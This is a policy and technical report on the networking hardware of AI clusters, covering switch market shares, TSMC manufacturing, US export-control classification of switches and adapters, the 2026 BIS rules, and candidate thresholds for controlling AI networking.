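Counting both Ethernet and InfiniBand, NVIDIA supplies roughly half of the scale-out switches in AI clusters by value, and companies that build around Broadcom's chips supply most of the rest. Ethernet switches account for a little over two-thirds of sales, and NVIDIA sells about a quarter of those, or a sixth of the total. It also sells almost all the InfiniBand switches, which make up most of the remaining third. A regulator that dealt with NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco and Marvell would cover nearly every fast switch chip outside China.

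### InfiniBand, scale-up switches and adapters

NVIDIA acquired its InfiniBand business when it bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020. No other company makes InfiniBand switches on a comparable scale. Demand for them closely follows demand for NVIDIA's GPUs. A Dell'Oro analyst quoted in Converge Digest attributed a surge in InfiniBand sales in late 2025 to the launch of the Blackwell Ultra GPU. A buyer that loses access to InfiniBand can use Ethernet instead, so NVIDIA's near-monopoly gives a regulator less power than the market share suggests.

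NVIDIA's position is strongest in scale-up switches. NVLink is the most common scale-up network for now, but Dell'Oro expects Ethernet to overtake it in the long run and an open alternative, UALink, to grow as well, Converge Digest reports. Ethernet scale-up switches were only due to start selling in quantity in the second half of 2026. If the forecast is right, this layer will become less concentrated, and more of its switches will come from companies that don't sell accelerators. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Switch Market Will Push Past $100 Billion by 2030* (2026) counts both scale-up and scale-out switches in that total.

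Adapters have more suppliers. NVIDIA sells the ConnectX and BlueField lines, while Broadcom, AMD and Intel sell competing products. Amazon uses its own Nitro adapters in its servers. NVIDIA doesn't publish its adapter revenue, but its total networking revenue was $14.8 billion in the quarter to April 2026, about three times the figure a year earlier. By IDC's count, NVIDIA's Ethernet switches brought in $2.1 billion in the quarter to March. Its InfiniBand switches are unlikely to have brought in more than $5 billion, because all vendors' data-centre Ethernet switches sold for $10.0 billion and Ethernet outsells InfiniBand by about two to one in AI clusters. At least half of NVIDIA's networking revenue must therefore have come from NVLink switches, adapters, DPUs and cables.

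### Switches sold as part of a rack

Most NVLink switches and many of the adapters are not sold separately. A buyer of a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack gets both along with the GPUs. NVIDIA told investors that NVLink "really turbocharged our networking business", according to CRN's *Nvidia's AI Dominance Expands To Networking As It Makes Bigger CPU Push*. NVIDIA's networking revenue reached $31 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, more than ten times what it was in the year NVIDIA bought Mellanox, according to CRN's *Nvidia Hits Record Quarterly Growth, Says It's The 'World's Largest Networking Business'*.

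Yvette Schmitter, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), says that companies "can't buy GPUs without also buying the networking and software stack". This is true of the network inside the rack but too strong for the network between racks. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI all buy large numbers of Ethernet switches for AI, and Celestica could not lead that market if every GPU came with a full set of NVIDIA switches. NVIDIA also still sells GPUs in server-sized sets to manufacturers that choose some of the other parts themselves.

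A government that blocks the sale of a complete rack blocks its NVLink switches and adapters along with its chips, so a separate rule for the switches and adapters would add little. Those parts would matter separately only to someone building a similar rack around other accelerators, and NVLink switches work only with chips that support NVLink. A rule on scale-out switches would still add something, because buyers can get those from another company and connect them to accelerators of any make.

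Racks also make the networking business harder to follow from outside. NVIDIA's results for the quarter to April 2026 separated networking from computing "under the previous sub-markets". In the next quarter, NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion without that split, and NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) divided it by type of customer instead. If networking still makes up a fifth of the total, it brought in about $21 billion of the $107.6 billion that NVIDIA reported for the quarter to October 2026. Outside researchers depend on such guesses, though a government with legal powers to demand sales records would not.

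### Shared dependence on TSMC

None of the main switch-chip designers owns an advanced chip factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, also makes the fastest switch chips. It makes both Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chip and NVIDIA's Rubin GPU with its 3-nanometre family of processes. A government that can influence whom TSMC serves can therefore stop a company from having switch chips or AI accelerators made there.

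They also share a design problem. Data moves inside a chip on many parallel wires, but it has to leave through far fewer connections, each running much faster. A circuit called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) makes the conversion. A 102.4 Tb/s switch chip needs 512 of these circuits at 200 Gb/s each, and they have to recover a clean signal after a circuit board or cable has weakened it. Accelerators use the same kind of circuit for their scale-up links. Broadcom, NVIDIA and Marvell design their own, while smaller chip companies can license designs from specialists such as Synopsys and Cadence. A company that can't get a good SerDes will struggle to build a competitive switch chip even if it has access to a modern factory.

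The two kinds of chip need very different amounts of factory capacity. The network of 8,192 accelerators described earlier has 192 switches. Even if each switch chip used as much silicon as an accelerator, the switches would account for only about 2% of the combined silicon. For the network in AMD's cost comparison, the share would be 4%. NVLink switches need far more capacity because there is one for every two GPUs.

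Packaging is also less of a constraint for switch chips than for accelerators. Leading accelerators need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC joins to the processor with an advanced packaging method called CoWoS. Shortages of this memory and of CoWoS capacity have limited accelerator production. Tomahawk chips don't need these stacks because they store waiting packets in memory on the chip. This difference may shrink, because NVIDIA now sells Spectrum-6 switches with co-packaged optics, which put the parts that convert electrical signals to light next to the switch chip in the same package.

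Although the same factories make both, a country that lost access to TSMC would therefore find it easier to replace switch chips than accelerators. This makes control over advanced manufacturing a weaker control on switches. A small production line with poor yields might make enough switch chips for several large clusters but too few accelerators for one. The country could also use older processes. TSMC's 7-nanometre process was good enough for the 25.6 Tb/s generation of switch chips, which offers 64 ports at 400 Gb/s. By the formulas given earlier, a three-tier network of these chips needs about 640 switches for 8,192 accelerators, which is more than three times as many as with the next generation but still far fewer than the number of accelerators.

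### Comparison with accelerators

Accelerators come from fewer companies than finished data-centre Ethernet switches, where the largest seller has just over a fifth of the market. GPU servers brought in $87.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). If four-fifths of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue still came from computing products, those products brought in about $71 billion in its own quarter, which ended a month later. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because server makers add parts and a margin, but they suggest that other GPU makers sell little by comparison. NVIDIA's main competition comes from AMD and from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

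At the chip level, networking suppliers overlap more with accelerator suppliers. NVIDIA and Broadcom dominate switch chips for AI clusters, and Broadcom also helps Google design its TPUs. A government that regulated switch chips would largely be dealing with companies it already regulates as accelerator suppliers. This would keep administrative costs down, but a networking rule would give little protection if those companies failed to check their customers properly, since the same sales departments would be applying both rules.

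The small number of chip designers is most useful for setting standards. If NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco and Marvell added the same security feature to their next chips, nearly all new AI switches outside China would have it. Tracking the chips to their final users is much harder. Broadcom sells a chip to Celestica or Arista, which sells a switch to a cloud company, a distributor or a reseller, and each company may know only its own customer. Cisco also sells much of its equipment through resellers. Even the manufacturer of a white-box switch may not control the software that runs on it.

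The switches for a big cluster could also go unnoticed among ordinary sales. At the prices in AMD's comparison, one quarter's data-centre sales of $10.0 billion are equal to 125,000 to 150,000 top-end switches. The 192 switches needed for 8,192 accelerators are about one in 700 of these and would cost at most $15 million. Most switches cost less than top-end ones, so the real number sold is higher and the fraction is smaller. The accelerators would cost over $300 million at an assumed $40,000 each, and a purchase of that size is much more likely to attract attention.

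A limit on new sales would also not reach the switches already in data centres. The large cloud companies are replacing their equipment quickly. The share of data-centre switch revenue from 800 Gb/s switches rose from 18.3% in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.8% two quarters later. Many of the 400 Gb/s switches these companies retire will still work, and some will end up on the second-hand market. DeepSeek trained its V3 model over 400 Gb/s links.

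## How do export rules classify this hardware today?

US export rules have no entry specifically for AI networking hardware. Most switches and adapters fall under older entries for telecommunications or encryption equipment. A seller can usually ship them to an ordinary company in China without a licence, while the most powerful accelerators need one. One entry, for equipment that links computers, could require a licence for some switches, but its wording excludes adapters and probably most Ethernet switches.

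### Codes and reasons for control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which commercial goods need an export licence. Its Commerce Control List gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4A003, for example, the 4 is the category for computers, the A stands for equipment, and the last three digits identify the entry. Category 3 covers electronics, and category 5 covers telecommunications and information security. Goods under BIS's authority that fit no entry get the label EAR99.

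Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination as well as the item's code. Each code's entry lists one or more reasons for control, and a separate chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. National-security (NS) controls apply to China, so an item with an NS control needs a licence to go there unless an exception covers the sale. Anti-terrorism (AT) controls apply to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. An item with only an AT control can go to China without a licence, unless the exporter knows of a forbidden use or the buyer is on a restricted list. The restrictions on AI chips rest mainly on a third reason, regional stability (RS).

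### The entry for equipment that links computers

The closest match for AI networking is paragraph 4A003.g. As of August 2026, the government's online text, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, applies this paragraph to equipment "specially designed" to aggregate the performance of digital computers through external connections faster than 2.0 Gbyte/s per link in one direction. Such equipment is controlled for national security (NS) reasons. Licence exception GBS lets exporters ship it to many countries without applying for a licence, but not to China.

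The speed limit excludes almost nothing in a modern data centre, so the scope of the entry depends on the rest of its wording. The limit of 2.0 Gbyte/s equals 16 Gb/s, which even the 25 Gb/s ports common on ordinary servers exceed. A 400 Gb/s port runs at 25 times the limit, and an 800 Gb/s port at 50 times.

Whether an entry covers a switch depends mostly on whether the switch is "specially designed" for the function in that entry. Under the regulations, equipment meets this test if its development gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for that function. Among scale-out switches, an InfiniBand switch probably comes closest, because supercomputers were its main market for years. An Ethernet switch built around Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 can join accelerators, but it can also carry web traffic or connect storage, so its seller can argue that it was not specially designed to combine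 computers. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X falls between the two because it uses Ethernet, but NVIDIA designed and markets it for AI clusters.

A note to the paragraph then exempts internal connections (such as backplanes), passive equipment, "network access controllers" and "communication channel controllers". The regulations define a network access controller as a physical interface to a shared network that picks out the packets addressed to it, and a channel controller as an interface that controls the flow of digital information. A network adapter fits at least the second definition. The exemption matters a great deal because a cluster has at least one adapter per accelerator, and modern adapters do much of the work of avoiding congestion.

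NVLink switches are harder to classify. They are designed to make many GPUs work as one machine, so they easily meet the "specially designed" test. However, a seller could argue that they are internal connections because they sit in the same rack as the GPUs. The counter-argument is that the rack's many server trays are separate computers, so the links between them are external. That argument will be stronger if NVIDIA builds its planned NVLink domains of 1,152 GPUs, which have to span several racks.

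Two notes at the start of category 4 also separate NVLink from Ethernet. Under the first, equipment that performs "local area network" functions, which clearly includes Ethernet switches, must also be evaluated against the telecommunications entries in category 5. Under the second, control units that directly connect the buses or channels of processors or their main memory don't count as telecommunications equipment. The second note could reasonably cover NVLink switches, because NVLink lets GPUs read and write each other's memory. The switches would then stay under the computer entries.

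A switch that falls outside 4A003.g can still come under 4A994.j, which covers equipment "specially designed" for external connection of computers at more than 80 Mbyte/s, with the same exemptions. Even a basic gigabit office port, at 125 Mbyte/s, exceeds that speed, and the equipment does not have to aggregate the computers' performance. But 4A994 has only an AT control, so two switches of the same speed can differ in whether they need a licence for China, depending on whether they were designed to aggregate computers' performance.

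### Telecommunications and encryption entries

Most ordinary switches fit better in 5A991, the entry for telecommunications equipment outside the stricter controls. It covers packet switches and routers, and its paragraph c.11 covers "optical switching", which would include an optical circuit switch like Google's Palomar. The entry has only an anti-terrorism (AT) control. An optical switch could in theory fall under 4A003.g instead, if its maker had designed it specially for a TPU pod. That argument is weaker for Palomar because Google also uses it in its general data-centre networks, and because a device that only redirects light might count as passive equipment.

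Encryption can move a device to another entry. Many data-centre switches can encrypt traffic between buildings, and DPUs such as NVIDIA's BlueField line can encrypt it for each server. These products fall under 5A002, which has an NS control and a special encryption control, or under 5A992, which covers mass-market encryption products and has only an AT control. 5A002 blocks few commercial sales because a licence exception called ENC allows companies to export most such equipment to non-government buyers in China, subject to conditions that include prior government review for some products.

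The encryption entries would be a poor basis for controlling AI clusters. According to the eCFR, the information-security part of category 5 does not apply to an item whose encryption function is absent or removed. A manufacturer could therefore take an adapter out of 5A002 by disabling its encryption, without affecting how well it carries gradients.

Exporters normally choose the code themselves. NVIDIA runs a public lookup by part number that gives the code it applies to each product, whether the product qualifies for the ENC exception, and the number of any BIS ruling. The company does not warrant that these codes are right. Where BIS has made no ruling, the code on a switch is only its seller's legal opinion. Two sellers could reasonably classify similar switches differently, especially where the code depends on the meaning of "specially designed".

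The table shows the most likely classification of each kind of hardware on a plain reading of the entries. The last column assumes a civilian buyer who is not on any restricted list.

| Hardware | Likely entry | Main reason for control | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet switch without encryption | 5A991 or 4A994.j | AT | No |
| Switch designed specially to combine computers | 4A003.g | NS | Yes |
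| Network adapter without encryption | 5A991 | AT | No |
| Switch, adapter or DPU with encryption | 5A992 or 5A002 | AT or NS | Usually not, because of the ENC exception |
| Optical circuit switch | 5A991.c.11 | AT | No |
| Switch chip sold on its own | 3A991 | AT | No |
| Rack or server with controlled AI chips | 4A090 or a .z paragraph | RS | Yes |

### Why a switch chip is not an AI chip

Entry 3A090 covers AI chips and measures them mainly by total processing performance (TPP). To calculate TPP, an exporter doubles the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, because each one combines a multiplication with an addition, then multiplies the result by the length of the numbers in bits. NVIDIA's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, with the doubling already included, so its TPP is about 15,800.

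A chip falls under the stricter paragraph, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has high performance for its area. The second paragraph, 3A090.b, covers less powerful data-centre chips, also with a minimum TPP of 1,600. A logic chip with a TPP below 1,600 therefore falls under neither paragraph. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory.

An ordinary packet switch does no arithmetic of this kind, but NVIDIA's InfiniBand and NVLink switches can add gradients together as the data passes through. The rate at which data arrives through the ports limits how many additions such a switch can usefully perform. The Quantum-X800 has 144 ports at 800 Gb/s, so it receives at most 115.2 Tb/s, or 14.4 trillion 8-bit numbers per second. Adding a group of numbers takes one addition fewer than there are numbers, so the switch performs at most 14.4 trillion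 additions per second. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 115.

With 16-bit numbers, half as many arrive per second but each counts twice as much, so the result is still 115. In general, the TPP of a switch that adds incoming data is at most its capacity in terabits per second, whatever the length of the numbers. An exporter could object that TPP counts only multiply-accumulate operations, so a switch that cannot multiply has a TPP of zero. A strict regulator might instead count each addition as a full multiply-accumulate operation, which would double the 115.

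| Switch | Data received | TPP, one operation per addition | TPP, two operations per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 switch chip | 28.8 Tb/s | 29 | 58 |
| Tomahawk 6, if it could add | 102.4 Tb/s | 102 | 205 |
| Quantum-X800, whole switch | 115.2 Tb/s | 115 | 230 |
| Lowest TPP in 3A090.a or .b | | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Even on the strict count, the largest figure is about a seventh of the lowest threshold, 1,600. A switch would need a capacity of 800 Tb/s to reach that threshold, roughly eight times that of today's largest Ethernet switch chip, assuming designers don't add more arithmetic than the ports can use. If they did, the chip would start to resemble an accelerator, and 3A090 could then apply to it. Switch chips today fall under 3A991, an AT-only entry for other integrated circuits.

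### Complete racks

A switch needs a licence when it ships inside a rack with restricted accelerators. Entry 4A090.a covers any computer, assembly or component that contains a chip meeting the limits in 3A090.a, and 4A090.b does the same for the second tier of chips. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 72 such GPUs, so the whole rack, including its NVLink switches, adapters and cables, needs a licence for export to China.

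Some AI servers could fit more than one entry, such as 4A003 for high-performance computers and 5A002 for encryption products. The original 2022 chip rules covered such products with a catch-all for any other item on the list that met the AI limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the October 2023 revision, replaced the catch-all with paragraphs ending in .z in nine entries, so that the list shows which entries are affected. Each .z paragraph applies the RS control to items that fit the original entry and also meet the AI limits. For example, an encrypting server with restricted GPUs is classified under 5A002.z, and the exporter can't treat it as ordinary encryption equipment.

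One of these paragraphs, 4A003.z.2, refers directly to networking. It covers equipment that falls under 4A003.g, the entry for linking computers, and also meets the limits in 4A090. A switch that contains no AI chip can't meet those limits, however many accelerators it connects. The paragraph would cover a device that combines an accelerator with high-speed external links, so it closes a gap in the chip controls without adding a control on networking.

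The restrictions therefore depend on what the equipment contains. A buyer who already has accelerators, or gets them elsewhere, can still order Ethernet switches separately under an AT-only code. A replacement tray of NVLink switches without GPUs also falls outside 4A090, although it might need a licence under 4A003.g.

### The dropped data-rate threshold

The first AI-chip rule, in October 2022, regulated one aspect of networking. The original 3A090 covered a chip only if it could both calculate fast and exchange data quickly with other chips. This made some sense as a way to target chips for large clusters. A gaming GPU may calculate fast, but without fast links it is much less useful as one of thousands of chips training the same model, and a rule with both tests would not cover it.

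The rule was weak because a seller could escape it by changing only the links. NVIDIA did so with the H800, which had slower NVLink connections than the H100 but kept most of its arithmetic power for AI. DeepSeek then made up for some of the lost bandwidth with extra network adapters, which the rule did not cover.

In October 2023, BIS replaced the original paragraph with ones based on TPP and performance density. One stated aim was to simplify exporters' calculations. The change also meant that a slower link could no longer take a powerful chip out of the entry. This episode is only weak evidence against networking controls in general, because the old rule let a chip avoid control by staying under either the link-speed threshold or the arithmetic limit. A rule that restricted fast links as well as fast chips would not have this flaw, although DeepSeek's use of extra adapters suggests that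 it would have to cover the scale-out network too.

### End uses and end users

Even an AT-only switch can need a licence if the exporter knows it is going to certain uses or buyers. "Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs. Three groups of rules are relevant to AI clusters.

Section 744.23 of the regulations restricts items for supercomputers, and a large AI cluster can qualify as a supercomputer. In October 2023, BIS extended the supercomputer provisions, which already covered China and Macau, to all countries under a US arms embargo, a group known as D:5 that includes China. Because the section lists the codes it covers, the choice between two AT-only codes for a switch can matter under this rule, though it makes no difference in an ordinary sale. The exporter's own classification therefore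 matters more than the table above suggests.

Sections 744.21 and 744.22 cover military and military-intelligence uses and users. They can require a licence for some goods that a civilian buyer could get without one. These rules are hard to apply because a switch for a military laboratory is the same as a switch for a bank, and the seller may have little information beyond the buyer's own description.

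The Entity List, under section 744.11, names companies and institutions that cannot receive specified goods without a licence. For many of them, the licence requirement covers everything under BIS's authority, including AT-only and EAR99 items. The list is therefore the strongest existing tool for denying networking hardware to a known buyer. Several Chinese firms that make or use such hardware are on it.

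All three depend on the seller finding out who the final user is, which is hard when a switch chip passes through several companies on its way to a data centre. The rule for accelerators is easier to apply because the seller needs a licence for any Chinese buyer and any use, whereas the seller of an AT-only switch needs one only if it knows certain facts about the sale.

Buyers could also stockpile networking equipment before a wider control took effect. When companies complained that the 2022 rules took effect too quickly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Switches are easier to stockpile than accelerators because a cluster needs fewer of them and they cost much less.

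### Hardware from Israel and Taiwan

Much of this hardware originates in more than one country. NVIDIA got its InfiniBand business by buying the Israeli company Mellanox, and TSMC makes the fastest switch chips in Taiwan. US export rules depend more on the product than on the seller's nationality. If an Israeli team designed a product and a Taiwanese factory made it, having an American parent company does not alone bring it under BIS's authority.

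Such a product can come under BIS's authority in several ways. The simplest is by passing through the United States. Another is by containing too much restricted US content, which for China generally means more than 25% of the product's value. Only US parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination count towards this limit. Parts with only an AT control don't count for China, so an Israeli switch full of ordinary American components could still be below the 25% limit.

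The third way is through a foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with certain US technology, software or equipment. Such rules are powerful in semiconductors because chip factories everywhere use American tools. The rule for advanced computing, in section 734.9(h), now has worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). But it applies to AI chips and the products that contain them, so it doesn't cover ordinary switches. Another such rule can cover foreign products with an NS control, which might include a switch under 4A003.g. Others apply much more broadly when the buyer is one of certain companies on the Entity List.

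None of this makes much practical difference for an AT-only switch going to an unlisted civilian buyer in China, because the sale needs no licence even if BIS has authority over it. It would matter a great deal if a government created a new control. An entry for AI switches without its own foreign direct product rule would restrict shipments from the United States, but a similar switch could still be shipped from a Taiwanese factory to China. Israel and Taiwan could close that gap under their own export laws, but only if they agreed to adopt a similar control.

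Part of the current rules already applies to some switch chips when they are made. Foundries such as TSMC, and the companies that package and test chips for them, must presume that an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres, unless an approved or authorised company designed it or they can rebut the presumption in another permitted way. The term covers logic chips made with processes of about 16 nanometres or better, which includes fast switch chips. If a Chinese company asked TSMC to make one, TSMC would initially have to presume that it was an AI accelerator, even though its TPP is far below the threshold.

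In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* (2026) reported that the change makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC. That difficulty, which comes from a rule about AI chips, is a greater obstacle to a Chinese switch-chip industry than anything in the networking entries.

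### The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China

In January 2026, BIS made it easier to sell some accelerators to China. It previously presumed that it would refuse applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, but now reviews them case by case (Federal Register, 2026). BIS gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The chips must already have been on sale in the United States, and the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to US customers.

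The rule requires the exporter to declare each chip's "interconnect bandwidth" but sets no limit on it. This is the total rate at which the chip can exchange data in both directions through all its inputs and outputs, except with other chips in the same package. An independent US laboratory then tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chip's interconnect, processing and memory figures are no higher than declared. BIS could use the declarations when it decides on a licence, and it could use the same measure if it wanted to bring back a data-rate threshold.

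The definitions leave one possible way around the memory limit. Bandwidth to memory that a chip reaches over an external link doesn't count as memory bandwidth if the exporter includes it in the interconnect figure. Of the two, only memory bandwidth has a ceiling, so a designer could in principle move some memory to the other side of a very fast link. But chips must already be on sale, which prevents companies from designing new ones for this purpose, and applicants must explain any change to a model's specifications.

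The rule contains no separate condition on switches, adapters or the number of chips a buyer may connect. A Chinese company with a licence for H200s can generally buy AT-only Ethernet switches for them without another licence. The declared bandwidth describes a single chip and doesn't restrict the cluster around it, so BIS could not use it alone to let Chinese companies run models but stop them from training the largest ones.

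### The diffusion rule and its legal status

The published regulations can be misleading about where AI hardware needs a licence. The August 2026 text in eCFR still required one for 4A090.a computers, and for the matching .z items, to every destination. That requirement came from BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The framework created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with exceptions for favoured countries and buyers. It also added a control on the weights of some advanced AI models.

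The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations, which left exporters unsure about the parts that had merely written down older guidance. On 19 November 2026, a new interim final rule formally removed most of it, including several licence exceptions and the entry for model weights. Morrison Foerster identifies two important provisions that remain: an exception for advanced chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. The diffusion rule never controlled AI networking equipment separately, and covered it only as part of a product that met the AI-chip limits.

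### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

The same interim rule restricts remote access to accelerators. BIS had taken the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy for use at home. BIS (2026) announced that the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls on physical shipments. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

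An exporter now needs a licence to send AI chips, or computers containing them, anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The rule also applies if the data centre's use changes after the export. Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for some US-owned buyers.

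The rule covers 3A090 chips other than high-bandwidth memory, 4A090 computers, the .z items, and associated software and technology. It does not cover ordinary switches and adapters, so a data centre that lost access to American accelerators under the rule could still buy its network equipment from American companies.

Networking also affects which chips count towards the rule's limit. The limit of 12 million TPP applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities joined by a network so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 H200s each would be below the limit if counted separately, at about 7.9 million TPP each, but would exceed it if linked, at about 15.8 million.

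This rule is a legal counterpart to an interconnect limit, and it gives data-centre operators a reason to keep groups of accelerators apart. Nothing in the hardware enforces the separation, so an operator could comply by running two sites as independent businesses with ordinary internet connections, then later join them by changing software. The definition is also open to dispute, because almost every data centre has digital links to others. Whether two sites work as a "unified whole" depends on how much data passes between them and what the data are for, and BIS would need the operator's network records to check. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

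## Could a rule single out AI networking from ordinary data-centre equipment?

Manufacturers sell the same Ethernet switches for AI, web hosting, storage and telecoms, and only the cabling and software differ. A rule aimed at AI therefore has to depend on either a property found only in AI networks or who is buying the equipment and why.

### Six possible thresholds

The table lists six tests a government could write into an export rule, with an example of what each would cover and how a seller or buyer could avoid it. The Tomahawk 5, Broadcom's previous switch chip, has half the capacity of the Tomahawk 6.

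| Test | Products covered | Ordinary use affected | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports of 800 Gb/s or more | Tomahawk 6, Quantum-X800, ConnectX-9 | Upgrades of general cloud data centres | Divide each port into four of 200 Gb/s |
| Chip capacity of 51.2 Tb/s or more | Tomahawk 5, Tomahawk 6, Spectrum-6 | Spine switches for web and storage traffic | Use several smaller chips |
| More than 128 ports at 400 Gb/s | Tomahawk 6, Spectrum-6, Quantum-X800 | Large telecoms routers | Offer fewer ports and add a network tier |
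| Lossless Ethernet or RDMA | Spectrum-6, ConnectX-9, BlueField-4 | Storage networks | Ship with the feature disabled |
| Arithmetic inside the switch | Quantum-X800, NVLink 6 Switch | Weather forecasting on supercomputers | Leave the addition to the accelerators |
| Sale together with accelerators | NVLink 6 Switch, Spectrum-6 sold with GPU racks | Storage links for a hospital's GPU servers | Order the switches separately |

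Port speed is easy to measure, and paragraph 4A003.g, the entry for equipment that links computers, already uses it. Operators can also change it easily by dividing an 800 Gb/s port into four 200 Gb/s ports, as builders of AI clusters do when they split a network into planes. A threshold of 200 Gb/s would cover the divided ports, but also nearly every new data-centre switch.

A chip's total capacity is harder to disguise, because dividing its ports doesn't change it. However, a limit of 51.2 Tb/s per chip would miss some of the most specialised AI switches. The version of NVIDIA's Quantum-X800 with co-packaged optics reaches 115.2 Tb/s by combining four chips of 28.8 Tb/s, each of which supplies a quarter of every port. An NVLink 6 switch chip also has a capacity of 28.8 Tb/s. The rule could add up all the chips in one box, but the manufacturer could then sell the four chips in separate boxes,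 because they work as separate planes. A limit of 25.6 Tb/s per chip would cover both products, but it would also cover ordinary Ethernet switches that are several years old.

A limit on radix relates more directly to cluster size, because the number of endpoints in a two-tier network rises with the square of the number of ports per switch. But at a fixed port speed, limiting radix is equivalent to limiting capacity, because 128 ports at 400 Gb/s add up to 51.2 Tb/s. A radix limit would also cover the modular routers that telecoms companies assemble from many circuit boards, which can have hundreds of fast ports even if none of their chips is exceptional.

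Lossless operation and RDMA would not single out AI networking, because storage systems need them too. Engineers developed the pause mechanism in lossless Ethernet largely to carry storage traffic, and it is now a standard feature of data-centre switches. A seller could disable it, and the buyer could turn it back on in software. Adapters that recover quickly from lost packets don't need a lossless switch.

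Arithmetic inside the switch is the feature that best separates AI networking from ordinary networking, because web servers and storage systems have no gradients to add. Scientific supercomputers would be the main other systems affected by a rule on this feature. But a buyer can manage without it. When the switch adds the gradients, each accelerator sends its gradient once and receives the total once. In ring all-reduce, the accelerators add the gradients themselves and each sends almost twice as much data, so an exchange limited by bandwidth takes up to twice as long. If that exchange took up a fifth of each training step, losing the feature would lengthen the step by at most a fifth.

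Getting around a test based on joint sale doesn't even require a new design. The buyer can order accelerators and networking equipment from different companies, and a buyer who already has accelerators needs to order only the networking equipment.

If the rule covers only switches that meet all the tests, a seller can avoid it by making a switch that fails one, as NVIDIA did when it slowed the H800's links to avoid the 2022 chip rule. If the rule covers any switch that meets at least one test, it affects all the ordinary uses in the table. Total capacity, counted across the whole device, is probably the best single test. Avoiding it forces the buyer to pay for more boxes and cables, whereas dividing ports or disabling a feature to avoid other tests costs very little.

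### Supercomputers and clusters in the 1990s

The United States had a similar problem with supercomputers in the 1990s. In 1984 it had agreed with Japan to control exports of the ten or so fastest models. From 1991, the two countries instead used a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). They set it at 195 Mtops and raised it to 1,500 in 1994, but ordinary workstations were improving so fast that manufacturers kept asking for further increases.

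Researchers had meanwhile begun to build clusters from ordinary computers and commercial networks. Some used Ethernet, while others paid for a faster specialised network such as Myrinet, from the American company Myricom. The Mtops measure applied to individual computers and gave no way to rate a cluster.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) concluded in *Building on the Basics*, a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments, that the government could no longer effectively control computers below about 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They expected this level to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. In their view, a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once many units were in use and a second-hand market had formed.

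They reasoned that a cluster of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable component. A typical cluster used standard workstations, commercial networking and free software, none of which a government could easily control. Clusters could not always replace supercomputers, because their networks usually had 10 to 100 times less bandwidth and 10 to 100 times more delay than the connections inside a supercomputer. They did well on tasks that split into independent parts, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction, where processors constantly exchange results.

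The interconnect was one of the main differences between a supercomputer and a room full of workstations, yet the Mtops measure ignored it. Goodman and colleagues recommended that any future test account for interconnect bandwidth and delay, along with memory, reliability and other features. They wanted the test to count the interconnect as part of a whole computer and to start from the military applications the government hoped to prevent. They also asked for a separate study of networked systems, which they expected to remain a problem for export policy.

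India's experience shows how a buyer could respond to restrictions. Its weather bureau installed an American Cray supercomputer in 1986, under safeguards that kept the country's scientists from using it. Frustrated by such conditions and by the cost of foreign machines, Indian engineers built their own from parts they could buy. The Param 8600 of 1992 combined Intel processors with transputers, which were British processors with built-in communication links. A 64-processor version could perform 1.5 billion operations per second. Chinese and Russian institutes also used transputers, partly because they were easy to connect. A rule on switches alone would leave a similar gap today, because some accelerators, including Google's TPUs, have switches built in.

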